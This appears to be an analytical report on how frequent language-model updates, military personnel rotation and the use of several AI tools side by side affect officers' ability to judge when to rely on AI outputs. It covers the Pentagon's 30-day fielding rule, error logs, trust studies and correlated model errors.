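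The circular also warns manufacturers to consider all the changes an aircraft has accumulated, not just the latest. This may matter even more for software. Suppose the error rate in summaries starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with each monthly update. After six updates, it is 4%. A team that compared each version only with the one before might never see a change large enough to justify a training course. It should compare the new version with the one officers last trained on.

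The analogy is weaker for deciding what to practise. MCAS followed a fixed rule, so the same false reading produces the same movement every time in an accurate simulator. Boeing could have described that rule in a paragraph. A language model's new errors may be scattered across thousands of documents with no rule that anyone can state, and the supplier may not know about most of them. The supplier can disclose a new filter or a changed instruction to the model, but not a mistake that nobody has found. Officers can practise on examples and learn the new error rates, but a course can't prepare them for each new error as a simulator can prepare pilots for a known fault.

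Language models are also updated far more often than aircraft. The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which is about one new version every four years. If a model were updated monthly, a board that spent three months on each update would always be behind. An armed force could run the short test on every update and give the full course only when officers fail the test, though even this depends on how long it can keep using the old version.

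MCAS acted on its own rather than giving pilots advice they could choose to accept, so their problem was not over-reliance. The Lion Air crews did not know it existed. An officer can usually leave a summary unread or open its source, and he rarely has only seconds to decide, but he gets no stick shaker or pressure on the controls when the summary is wrong. The MAX is good evidence for disclosing changes and for testing people under realistic conditions, but much weaker evidence on whether a differences course would keep officers checking summaries that nearly always look right.

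## Model release schedules and military training cycles

Before pilots can fly a new version of an airliner, the FAA decides what training they need. The US defence department has no comparable step for language models. It has set a deadline for delivering new models but none for retraining their users. Staff courses can last most of a year, long enough for a supplier to replace its leading model several times.

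### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the defence department, set the deadline in an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to agree a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He makes this "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition".

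The rule covers what suppliers must make possible, so it doesn't require every headquarters to switch models on day 30. But Hegseth clearly wants speed. He lists testing and software authorisation among possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The CDAO has to measure how quickly it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the unclassified text includes no instruction to measure whether users accept wrong outputs.

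President Trump signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It gave departments 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. By the same date, they had to develop a national-security AI curriculum and submit standard testing methods. The curriculum must cover the capabilities and limits of current AI, so parts of it will need revising whenever the leading models change. But the directive requires only one review a year of departments' AI guidance.

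### Planned and actual fielding dates

GenAI.mil, the department's website for AI tools, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported 1.3 million users by April 2026, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July. These totals don't show how many people rely on the site every day.

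New models have generally arrived on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, later than planned. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). The Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* says xAI's Grok was planned for early 2026. Both arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

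| Model | Planned for GenAI.mil | Available on GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | within 30 days of release, under the January rule | April 2026, about 8 weeks after release |
| ChatGPT | early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Grok | early 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | soon after December 2025 | dropped from the plans |

Some users had tried Gemini 3.1 Pro in a preview for several weeks before April, so the preview may have come close to the 30-day target. ChatGPT went live only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Security testing is necessary, but it doesn't show where a model will make mistakes in a summary or a fuel table.

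Agreements can also be mistaken for deployments. In May, the department signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The eight include Oracle and NVIDIA, which are better known for computing infrastructure than for language models, so officers did not gain eight new models when the agreements were signed.

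The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, was due to shut down on 31 December 2025, 22 days after GenAI.mil opened, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. The Air Force had launched it in June 2024, and 700,000 people across the department had used it. DefenseScoop reported that users would lose their chat histories and workspaces, and that the Air Force had provided no way to export them. Trainers would need a record of a tool's mistakes to compare it with its replacement, and old chats may hold the only such record.

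The overlap was even shorter for GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The CDAO (2026) retired it on 26 June, when users had only test access to its replacement on GenAI.mil. The CDAO expected the full version later that summer.

The services moved at different paces. A January memorandum told Navy commands to switch to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the Army kept its own CamoGPT alongside the new platform.

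### Losing a supplier

The largest change of 2026 came from a contract dispute, not a model release. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the US Defense Department wanted them available for all lawful purposes. Around the end of February, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August, a federal judge ruled the department's actions illegal, but a second case was still before an appeals court.

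By then, Claude was part of daily military work. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

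Users may like a model and still not know where it errs. The Maven users had months of experience with one company's model, and some of the cues they had learned for when to rely on it may not apply to another company's model. Michael gave no figures on errors or on how well users caught them.

### How long the training calendar is

The US Army's main resident staff course, at Fort Leavenworth in Kansas, lasts about ten months. Britain's Advanced Command and Staff Course, at Shrivenham, lasts about eleven. Unit training cycles can be longer. The readiness model that the US Army introduced in 2021 gives units eight months to take on new equipment, eight to train and eight to be available for missions. Authorisations for US defence software have traditionally lasted up to three years.

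The table compares these periods with OpenAI's releases. In a 2026 table of models, the research organisation Epoch AI dates GPT-5 to August 2025, GPT-5.2 to December, GPT-5.4 to March 2026 and GPT-5.5 to April. That is three successors to GPT-5 in eight months, or one every 2.7 months on average.

| Activity | Length | New models from one supplier at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| US Army staff course | 10 months | about 4 |
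| British staff course | 11 months | about 4 |
| US Army unit cycle | 24 months | about 9 |
| Longest traditional software authorisation | 36 months | about 13 |

Three gaps between releases are too few for a forecast, and three successors came out during a ten-month course that began in August 2025. But if a staff college sets its syllabus before the year begins, by spring it could easily be teaching examples from a model that is several versions old.

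The military does not always field a model when it is publicly released, though. An Air Force officer who took that course and used only approved unclassified tools would not have used any of these models on GenAI.mil, because ChatGPT was added after the course ended. He might have started with NIPRGPT in August, switched to Gemini in December and received Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. He would still have had two changes in ten months, and the first replaced the whole tool.

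Some short courses can follow model releases more closely. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the War Department offers free live and recorded training for each platform. But a lesson on a platform may not change when the underlying model does, and it may teach people how to use the tool without covering where it errs.

Exercises may also become quicker to update. The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a task that would traditionally take a much larger staff six to nine months. OpenAI could release two or three models in that longer period. The department's figures don't measure the quality of the order, but they suggest that trainers could update exercise material between model releases if someone checks what the tool writes.

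### How much of the time staff are trained on the current model

Suppose trainers need R months after a model arrives to find its new errors and retrain the staff, and the next model arrives after I months. The staff then know the current model for this share of its life:

share = (I − R) ÷ I, or zero if R is longer than I

The gaps between OpenAI's four releases were roughly four, three and one months. Adding up the trained time over all eight months gives these results:

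| Time to retrain | Share of time trained on the current model |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 81% |
| 1 month | 63% |
| 2 months | 38% |
| 4 months | 0% |

A fielding delay doesn't change these shares if every model arrives equally late, because all the arrival dates move back by the same amount. The department's eight-week lag therefore gives trainers more time only if they can work with the new model during those weeks.

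The calculation assumes that every update makes the old training wrong, though many updates probably won't. The figures also apply much more to reliance cues than to verification habits.

### The case for speed and the case for waiting

Hegseth argues that the department can't work with models that are "months or years old", and delay does have drawbacks. One US official told Vincent that he pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, rather than the age of the models. But people with poor official tools may be tempted to use unofficial ones. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT partly to stop troops from putting sensitive data into unauthorised systems. An old model may also remain open to attacks that a newer one resists.

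Delay could also waste a lead over rivals. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford report in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on one leaderboard had narrowed from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. A few months' delay might use up a lead that small, though a leaderboard doesn't measure how well a staff works with a model.

The War on the Rocks article warns that a 30-day deadline can compress testing, so that operators receive a model before anyone knows how it fails. They may then defer to it too much, or learn to distrust it and work around it. The article accepts that many of the old barriers needed removing, and calls for more capacity to test and train instead of a return to the old pace.

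Each argument can be right about different updates. The table compares two updates for the planning staff, which checks only its estimates. The earlier update moved errors into the summaries, while a hypothetical one halves the errors in both estimates and summaries.

| Update | Missed errors a month with the old model | With the new model and old habits | With the new model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
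| Moves errors into summaries | 8 | 32 | 28 |
| Halves errors everywhere | 8 | 4 | 4 |

If the update were delayed by a month, the staff would miss 24 fewer errors in the first case and 4 more in the second. Until officers have retrained, the useful comparison is how well they work with each model given their present habits. It would be wrong to delay every update by a fixed period or to rush every one.

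### Keeping a version fixed

Version pinning means staying on one version of a model until the customer chooses to change. It would let a staff college use the same model all year, or let a unit finish an exercise and deploy with the model it trained on.

NSPM-11 gives US buyers some grounds to demand this. It requires departments to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which missions depend. But it doesn't define a material change, so a contracting office might allow a new system prompt that strips caveats from summaries without reviewing it. An official's approval also doesn't ensure that officers learn of the change.

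MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes recent guidance that lets buyers ask suppliers for model documentation and evaluations. The guidance concerns truthfulness and political neutrality, but a buyer could reasonably ask in the same contract for error rates before and after each model update.

Pinning has limits even with a good contract. Abraham and Bucknall's work on silent updates showed that filters and routing can change around a fixed model. A pinned model also falls further behind newer models each month, so the eventual change may be larger and need a longer training course. A customer can also lose the supplier altogether, as the Maven users did. Officers therefore need some practice on a second model even if they expect to keep the first.

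A sensible limit would be to hold a model version for one exercise or deployment and let commanders end the hold early for a serious security flaw. Holding a version for a whole staff course is harder to justify, because graduates who have spent ten months on one model may have to use a different one in their next post.

### Overlap and short acceptance exercises

An overlap period keeps the old model available after the new one arrives. Trainers can run both on the same documents and find where their errors differ. A headquarters can also keep using the old model for summaries while officers learn to check summaries from the new one. The 22 days between GenAI.mil's launch and NIPRGPT's closure included Christmas but would have allowed some of this.

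Only the trainers need both models for the comparison, so a force could move most users to the new model immediately and keep the old one for a small team for another month or two. This would cost less than running both for everyone. If the supplier won't allow that, the team can save the old model's answers to a few hundred test documents before the supplier withdraws it.

The military can then use the results to decide who needs training. If error rates have changed, a sample of ordinary officers takes a short acceptance exercise on the new model, similar to the FAA's test of pilots who know only the old aircraft. A course follows only if the sample does badly.

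A short exercise can detect a large change. Suppose ten officers each judge 20 outputs, 5 of which are wrong, with the errors split between summaries and estimates in the same proportion as in real work. That gives 50 decisions about wrong outputs. The officers would accept about 44 of the 50 after the update that moved errors into summaries, compared with 8 or 9 before it. The 150 decisions about correct outputs would show whether they had also started rejecting good work.

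Detecting smaller changes requires more people. If over-reliance rose from 20% to 35%, two exercises of this size would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance threshold. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 135 decisions about wrong outputs in each exercise, or at least 27 officers, whom several headquarters could supply together.

The department's trainers could run such an exercise, marking outputs and testing officers, while a model is in preview. Users had the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro for several weeks before its general release. Elbaum goes further, proposing military liaisons inside AI companies and exclusive military access to some models before their public release. He wants to preserve a military lead, but early access would also let testing start before the 30-day period begins.

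Someone in each unit would have to run the exercise. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, the department's GenAI Task Force builds tools alongside units and relies on trained "champions" to spread them. These champions could give 20 outputs to ten colleagues on an ordinary afternoon. They would need someone else to prepare the answers and a commander willing to delay a popular new model when the results are bad.

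## Personnel rotation and what a unit forgets

The champion who runs an acceptance exercise in March may move to another base in June, and his replacement may not know that the exercise took place. A staff can lose what it has learned about a tool this way even if no one forgets anything. To keep that knowledge, the staff has to pass it on as people come and go, and drop the parts that an update has made wrong.

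### Knowing whom to ask

Suppose the planning staff has 24 members. One major has noticed that the tool confuses two similarly named villages, and a sergeant knows that it drops the last rows of long fuel tables. A captain who has seen neither error is still fairly safe if he knows to ask the sergeant about tables. Psychologists use the term "transactive memory" for a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. It lets a group use more knowledge than any one member has, but only while the members know each other.

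Rotation breaks up these connections faster than it removes individual knowledge. If people serve for two years and leave at a steady rate, half of the 24 are gone after a year. But the captain can ask the sergeant only if both are still there. The 24 members form 276 pairs, and only 66 (24%) are intact a year later.

Telling colleagues about an error helps the unit remember it. If only one member knows of it, there is a 50% chance that nobody does a year later. If three members know and departures are random, the chance falls to 11%. Handover notes should also preserve this knowledge, but an officer writes down only what he thinks is worth mentioning. After two years, he may check village names without thinking and forget to tell his successor to do it.

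### How long people stay

*Air Force Assignment Durations*, a RAND report by Atkinson, Harrington and colleagues (2026), analysed US Air Force personnel records from 2002 to 2025. Officers stayed at a base for an average of 2.74 years, and enlisted members for 3.40 years. Defence department policy sets a three-year minimum within the continental United States, but officers of every grade averaged less. Air Force personnel staff cautioned that shorter stays early in the period may have pulled the averages down. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2016) cites an earlier RAND finding that about a third of US service members move each year.

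Time in one staff post may be even shorter, because people also change jobs without leaving the base. The Air Force's records don't clearly identify those changes. One expert told Atkinson and colleagues that people spend six months learning a new place, 18 to 24 months doing the job and six months preparing to leave. If that is typical, 8 to 10 of the 24 planners are settling in or preparing to leave at any given time. This is one person's impression, though an Air Force official estimated that becoming effective takes even longer, about a year.

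### Shipyards and ambulances

Economists call an organisation's loss of production experience organisational forgetting. The best-known case is the American yards that built Liberty cargo ships in the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) found that knowledge gained through production faded rapidly, so the total number of ships a yard had built greatly overstated the knowledge it retained.

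*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a newsletter article, gives one estimate of knowledge loss as 15 to 25% a month and a later one, by Peter Thompson, as 3 to 6%. Over a year without production, the first range would leave 3 to 14% of the knowledge, and the second 48 to 69%. But Thompson's own paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), used records from the National Archives and found that the rate "may well be zero".

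The shipyards may also have had less learning to lose. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, linked the rise in output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, to more equipment and to lower quality, measured by the risk of serious fractures in the ships. The shipyards are therefore weak evidence that units forget quickly.

Ambulance crews provide better evidence because researchers could follow individuals. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured people in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. It measures the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Ambulance services send the closest available crew, so experienced paramedics can't choose the easy cases.

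Their basic model treats experience as a stock that shrinks each quarter and grows with new work:

experience now = λ × experience last quarter + runs this quarter

When David and Brachet treated each firm as a single unit, λ, the share of experience kept from one quarter to the next, was about 0.70, so roughly 24% of a firm's experience survived a year (0.70⁴). They then estimated separate rates for paramedics who stayed and those who left. In the version with the most controls, a firm kept 77% of a stayer's earlier experience each quarter but only 37% of a leaver's. The firm therefore loses 63% of a leaver's experience in a quarter, of which 23 percentage points would have faded anyway and 40 are due to the departure. David and Brachet conclude that turnover matters about twice as much as fading skill.

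These percentages describe a weighted count of past runs, so they don't mean that ambulances became three-quarters slower. The study also explains that others have found little effect of turnover because hiring and departure rates treat a firm that loses a veteran the same as one that loses a recruit. Those rates had no clear effect in the ambulance data either, once the researchers compared firms within the same area. A headquarters that counts only departures could miss the loss of the one sergeant who understood the fuel tables.

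Evidence from military units is thinner. Atkinson and colleagues cite studies linking cohesion, the bonds within a team, to better military performance, but a close team may still know nothing about a tool's errors. They also infer, mainly from research on civilian workplaces, that replacing people probably lowers a unit's average proficiency. They quote a US Marine Corps complaint that annual moves leave gaps in key leadership posts and that training suffers. This is a reason to expect poor handovers, but it doesn't measure how much knowledge a staff loses.

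### Three officers out of 24

With two-year tours, the planning staff gains one newcomer a month. Suppose each newcomer takes a reliance course once, on arrival, and the supplier updates the tool every three months. The number of people trained on the current version then rises from zero just after an update to three just before the next, and averages about 1.5.

The maximum is

staff × months between updates ÷ months in a tour = 24 × 3 ÷ 24 = 3

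The other 21 trained on seven earlier versions, three people on each. If two members compare what they learned, there is only about a 9% chance that they trained on the same version.

Longer tours make this worse, because fewer people arrive to take the course:

| Tour length | Newcomers a year | Trained on the current version just before an update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 3 |
| 2.74 years (US Air Force officer average) | about 9 | about 2 |
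| 5 years | about 5 | about 1 |

The defence department told the services in May 2025 to reduce moves, and Atkinson and colleagues modelled five-year stays for many Air Force posts. Longer tours should preserve transactive memory, but a staff on longer tours needs to tie training to model updates instead of new arrivals. Longer tours could also lead some people to leave. In a 2023 survey of people leaving the Air Force, 44% of the most junior enlisted members said that too few chances to move had influenced their decision, while 49% of majors and lieutenant colonels cited too many moves.

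If only one update in four changes the model's errors enough to matter, up to 12 of the 24 staff have relevant training. People also arrive in groups. If 12 arrive together each summer, half the staff may know the current version for up to three months, and then nobody does until the following summer.

### What to put in an error log

An error log could keep knowledge in the unit when people leave. David and Brachet suggest, but did not test, that failing to record experience may worsen the losses from both forgetting and turnover, because those who stay can't refresh their memories and newcomers have nothing to read.

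A log can also preserve outdated knowledge. Suppose the planning staff checks only the estimates, catches every error in them, and logs each one. The log covers five months with the old model and one month with the update that moved errors into summaries.

| | Actual errors | Errors in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates, old model | 200 | 200 |
| Summaries, old model | 40 | 0 |
| Estimates, new model | 4 | 4 |
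| Summaries, new model | 32 | 0 |

A newcomer who reads this log without version labels will find 204 errors in 1,200 estimates, a rate of 17%, although the current rate is 2%. Labelling each entry with the model version corrects that mistake, but it doesn't prevent the more dangerous mistake of assuming that summaries are safe because the log contains no errors in them. Nobody has checked any summaries. Each month's record therefore needs the number of checks as well as the number of errors, so that a newcomer can tell when a task has no recorded errors only because it was never checked.

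When an update arrives, the staff should mark the old entries in the error log as unconfirmed and run the saved documents through the new model. This shows which old warnings still apply, but it can't reveal new mistakes in work that the old model got right, because the log doesn't include that work. To catch those mistakes, the staff also needs a saved set of documents that the old model handled correctly, with the right answers.

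All this takes time, and a busy staff will put it off unless it is somebody's job. In *Tolerated Organizational Forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, a dissertation on civilian employees, Lee (2024) found that other tasks pushed aside efforts to preserve knowledge and that people had grown used to losing it. Putting one person in charge would help, but on a two-year tour that person will see eight versions of the tool and then leave. A deputy who arrives halfway through that tour could take over without a gap.

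A civilian who doesn't rotate might do the job for longer. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on two aircraft makers whose managers replaced striking workers on the production line. Costs rose slightly around the strikes but soon returned to normal, and the economists argue that a firm forgets less when its managers know how to do the work. This gives some support to keeping one experienced person in place, although strikers come back and officers posted elsewhere usually don't. Lee's findings also suggest that a civilian post alone won't protect the knowledge.

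### Handovers and sharing between units

A handover exercise can show what the notes leave out. The outgoing and incoming officers separately judge the same 20 outputs from the current model, some with seeded errors, and then compare their answers. If the outgoing officer caught an error that his successor missed, he explains what made him check it. If he rejected a good estimate because the old model used to get that kind wrong, the exercise has exposed an outdated cue before he could pass it on. Nobody appears to have tested such exercises for language-model tools. They also need the two officers to overlap, but the gaps the Marine Corps describes will often prevent this. If they don't overlap, the outgoing officer could record his answers and reasons before he leaves.

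Sharing logs between units matters most for rare errors. If one kind of error occurs once in 5,000 outputs, a staff that handles 1,000 a month has only a 45% chance of seeing it before the next quarterly update, while ten such staffs together are almost certain to see it. A central log would also survive the turnover of any one staff. Its entries need to list the documents and standing instructions each tool used, since two headquarters with the same model may see different mistakes.

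Staffs still have to read the log. Argote and colleagues found some evidence that shipyards that began production later were more productive from the start, but yards already in production did not seem to learn from other yards. If staffs behave similarly, a central log will help a new headquarters more than an established one, unless someone turns the log's entries into exercises.

### Whether newcomers see more clearly

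Turnover could help when a tool changes often. Newcomers have no outdated cues and may be more suspicious of a tool that their colleagues have stopped questioning. David and Brachet make the related argument that new technology reduces the value of old experience, so a firm loses less when an experienced worker leaves.

By the planning staff's figures, this advantage is much smaller than the disadvantage of having no cues when the cues are right. Suppose a newcomer with no cues checks 200 of a month's 1,000 outputs at random. After the update, when the cues are wrong, he would miss about 29 errors, while colleagues who check only the estimates would miss 32. Before the update, when the cues were right, he would have missed 38 and they would have missed 8.

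There is little evidence that newcomers are more suspicious. David and Brachet estimated how much a new paramedic's recent runs counted relative to a veteran's. The ratio was 1.3, which favours the newcomer, but the standard error of 1.7 is too large to tell which counted for more. In the Berlin experiment, students who had seen twenty correct diagnoses were no less careful than those who had seen five. Newcomers may also bring cues from their last headquarters, since participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment carried beliefs about an assistant from one task to the next.

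A staff can get some of the benefit without relying on newcomers' attitudes by asking each newcomer to check 100 randomly chosen summaries in the first few weeks. This would take about eight hours. The newcomer would find one error on average at the old error rate and four after the update. With one arrival a month, the staff would regularly get a check of summaries that everyone else has learned not to check.

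## Using several language-model tools side by side

A newcomer may also be given three tools instead of one. Vincent reports that GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok so that personnel can use each model's strengths. To do that, an officer has to know each model's weaknesses too. With three tools and three kinds of work (summaries, estimates and fuel tables), he has nine error rates to remember. If each supplier updates its model every three months, one of the three changes every month on average. The tools answer the same questions in similarly fluent prose, so he can easily confuse one tool's error record with another's.

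Someone using several language-model tools can make the work easier by treating them as one system or by asking one to check another, but either shortcut can let errors through.

### One record for all the tools

Component-specific trust means judging each aid on its own record. Under system-wide trust, one aid's failures lower a person's trust in all the aids, and often how much the person uses them. Suppose the planning staff receives 100 summaries from each of two tools, and has time to check 100 of the 200. One tool gets 2 summaries wrong and the other gets 20 wrong. If the staff see the tools as a single system with an 11% error rate, they will split their checks evenly and find about 11 of the 22 errors. If they check only the worse tool's summaries, they will find 20.

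In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People lost trust in that subsystem but not in the other two. In most later experiments, people's trust in one component did affect their trust in others. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2009), Keller and Rice asked 36 people to watch two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate for the whole system. In the journal article *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), the aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, and an unreliable aid made people trust a reliable one less.

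Distrust also spread when the unreliable aid was a much smaller share of the system than one of two. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark, 2013), seven of eight gauges had perfect aids and one had an aid that was right 70% of the time, yet distrust spread to the other seven. False alarms spread it more than missed faults did. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports that false alarms had the larger effect both on whether people acted on the other aids' alarms and on whether they relied on those aids when they gave no alarm.

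The best source for effect sizes is a pair of surveys about imagined failures. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight, which for some of them included oxygen masks dropping by mistake, and then to rate their trust in five devices, including the autopilot and the landing gear. Another 120 people did the same for a rental car, with or without a faulty fuel light. The failure accounted for 37% of the variation in trust in the first survey and 33% in the second, once the researchers had set aside the other factors in the design. Those percentages cover all five devices, including the broken one, so they probably overstate how far distrust spread to the other four.

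Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, found a possible way to keep the records apart. They had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or through voice assistants. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different named voice for each room. Every assistant worked perfectly at first, and then the living-room lights began to fail 40% of the time. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100:

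| | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice, other rooms | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices, other rooms | 45 | 42 |

Lopez and colleagues conclude that a single voice encouraged system-wide trust and separate voices encouraged component-specific trust. But with one voice, trust in the other rooms rose, while in the gauge experiments it fell. Those rooms still worked perfectly, so the one-voice group's trust ended up closer to the rooms' actual reliability. Lopez and colleagues consider this reading but doubt it, because nothing about those rooms had changed. The number of voices also had no reliable effect on how often students used the assistants. Separate identities therefore changed what people said about the rooms, but the study doesn't show that they improved reliance.

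Making tools look different may not be enough to keep people's trust in them separate either. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which one bad drone lowered trust in three others, even though all four differed in colour, size and wing shape. Longer use may help more. Most of these studies gave people less than an hour with the system, and the three that lasted several days are among the few that found component-specific trust. Many of the studies that found system-wide trust also gave people a deadline or a second task. An officer might therefore learn over several months to judge each tool separately, but still judge them as a group on a busy night.

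### Distrust of unrelated algorithms

The gauges and drones belonged to one system, but *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested whether distrust also spreads between unrelated algorithms. In its survey-based experiment, people encountered several algorithms on different prediction tasks. Biswas and colleagues report that when one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others. The effect seemed to work through people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues' own experiment found that beliefs carried over between tasks within one assistant. They also describe work by Manoli and colleagues, in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully came to distrust AI systems in general, more than they generalised from one person's bad behaviour to other people.

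Nobody appears to have run such an experiment with named language models and measured whether people accept their outputs. If the pattern holds for these models, an officer who has just caught a serious mistake by Grok may start rejecting good work from Gemini.

Some spread of distrust would be sensible, though. In the eight-gauge experiment the other seven aids were perfect, so a failure of the eighth was no reason to doubt them. But language models often fail on the same questions. If one tool misreads a badly worded report, the officer has good reason to doubt all three on reports of that kind, but not on everything they produce.

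### How often models make the same mistake

Two tools mislead an officer by agreeing only if both are wrong on the same question and give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same answer when both were wrong | Expected from random guessing |
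|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, more accurate models were more likely to give the same answer, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy, having the same maker raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Using tools from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

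Those models are now old, but newer ones also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 test pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. With only two choices, models that are both wrong must agree, and this happened 7.7 times as often as it would if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

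effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

On 300 pairs about safety, a majority vote of the three was right 68% of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71%.

The most recent models show a similar overlap. In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate at labelling 483 passages of financial text. At least one model failed on 43 passages, and both failed on 27 of those. Each model therefore made 35 errors and failed on 77% of the passages that the other got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only two or three passages.

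Some of the overlap in errors may come from the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes a question on which all 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Faulty answer keys matter more for accurate models, since they can account for a larger share of those models' few errors. *FinGREAT* also acknowledges that some of its passages may be ambiguous. The overlap also varies between pairs of models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between models' results on everyday calculations. None of these tests used military documents.

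### What agreement is worth

An officer may still want to ask a second model, because it answers in seconds, while opening the source takes him five minutes. Suppose two tools are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Even if they always give the same answer when both are wrong, they agree on 82% of questions, and only 1.2% of those agreed answers (1 ÷ 82) are wrong.

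Now suppose that half of each tool's errors are shared and identical, and the rest never coincide. Both tools then give the same wrong answer to 5% of questions and the right answer to 85%. Of the agreed answers, 5 ÷ 90, or 5.6%, are wrong. With e as each tool's error rate and s as the share of its errors that the other tool repeats,

share of agreed answers that are wrong = s × e ÷ (1 − 2e + 2 × s × e)

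The table applies this to the two examples and, approximately, to the newer measurements.

| | Error rate of each model | Share of errors repeated | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Half of errors shared | 10% | 50% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, in pairs | 8% | about 60% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 7% | up to 77% | up to 6% |

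The last row gives upper limits because *FinGREAT* counts all passages that both models got wrong, even if they gave different wrong labels. In the example with half the errors shared, the officer might think that agreement has cut his risk from 10% to 1.2%, when it has reduced the risk by less than half.

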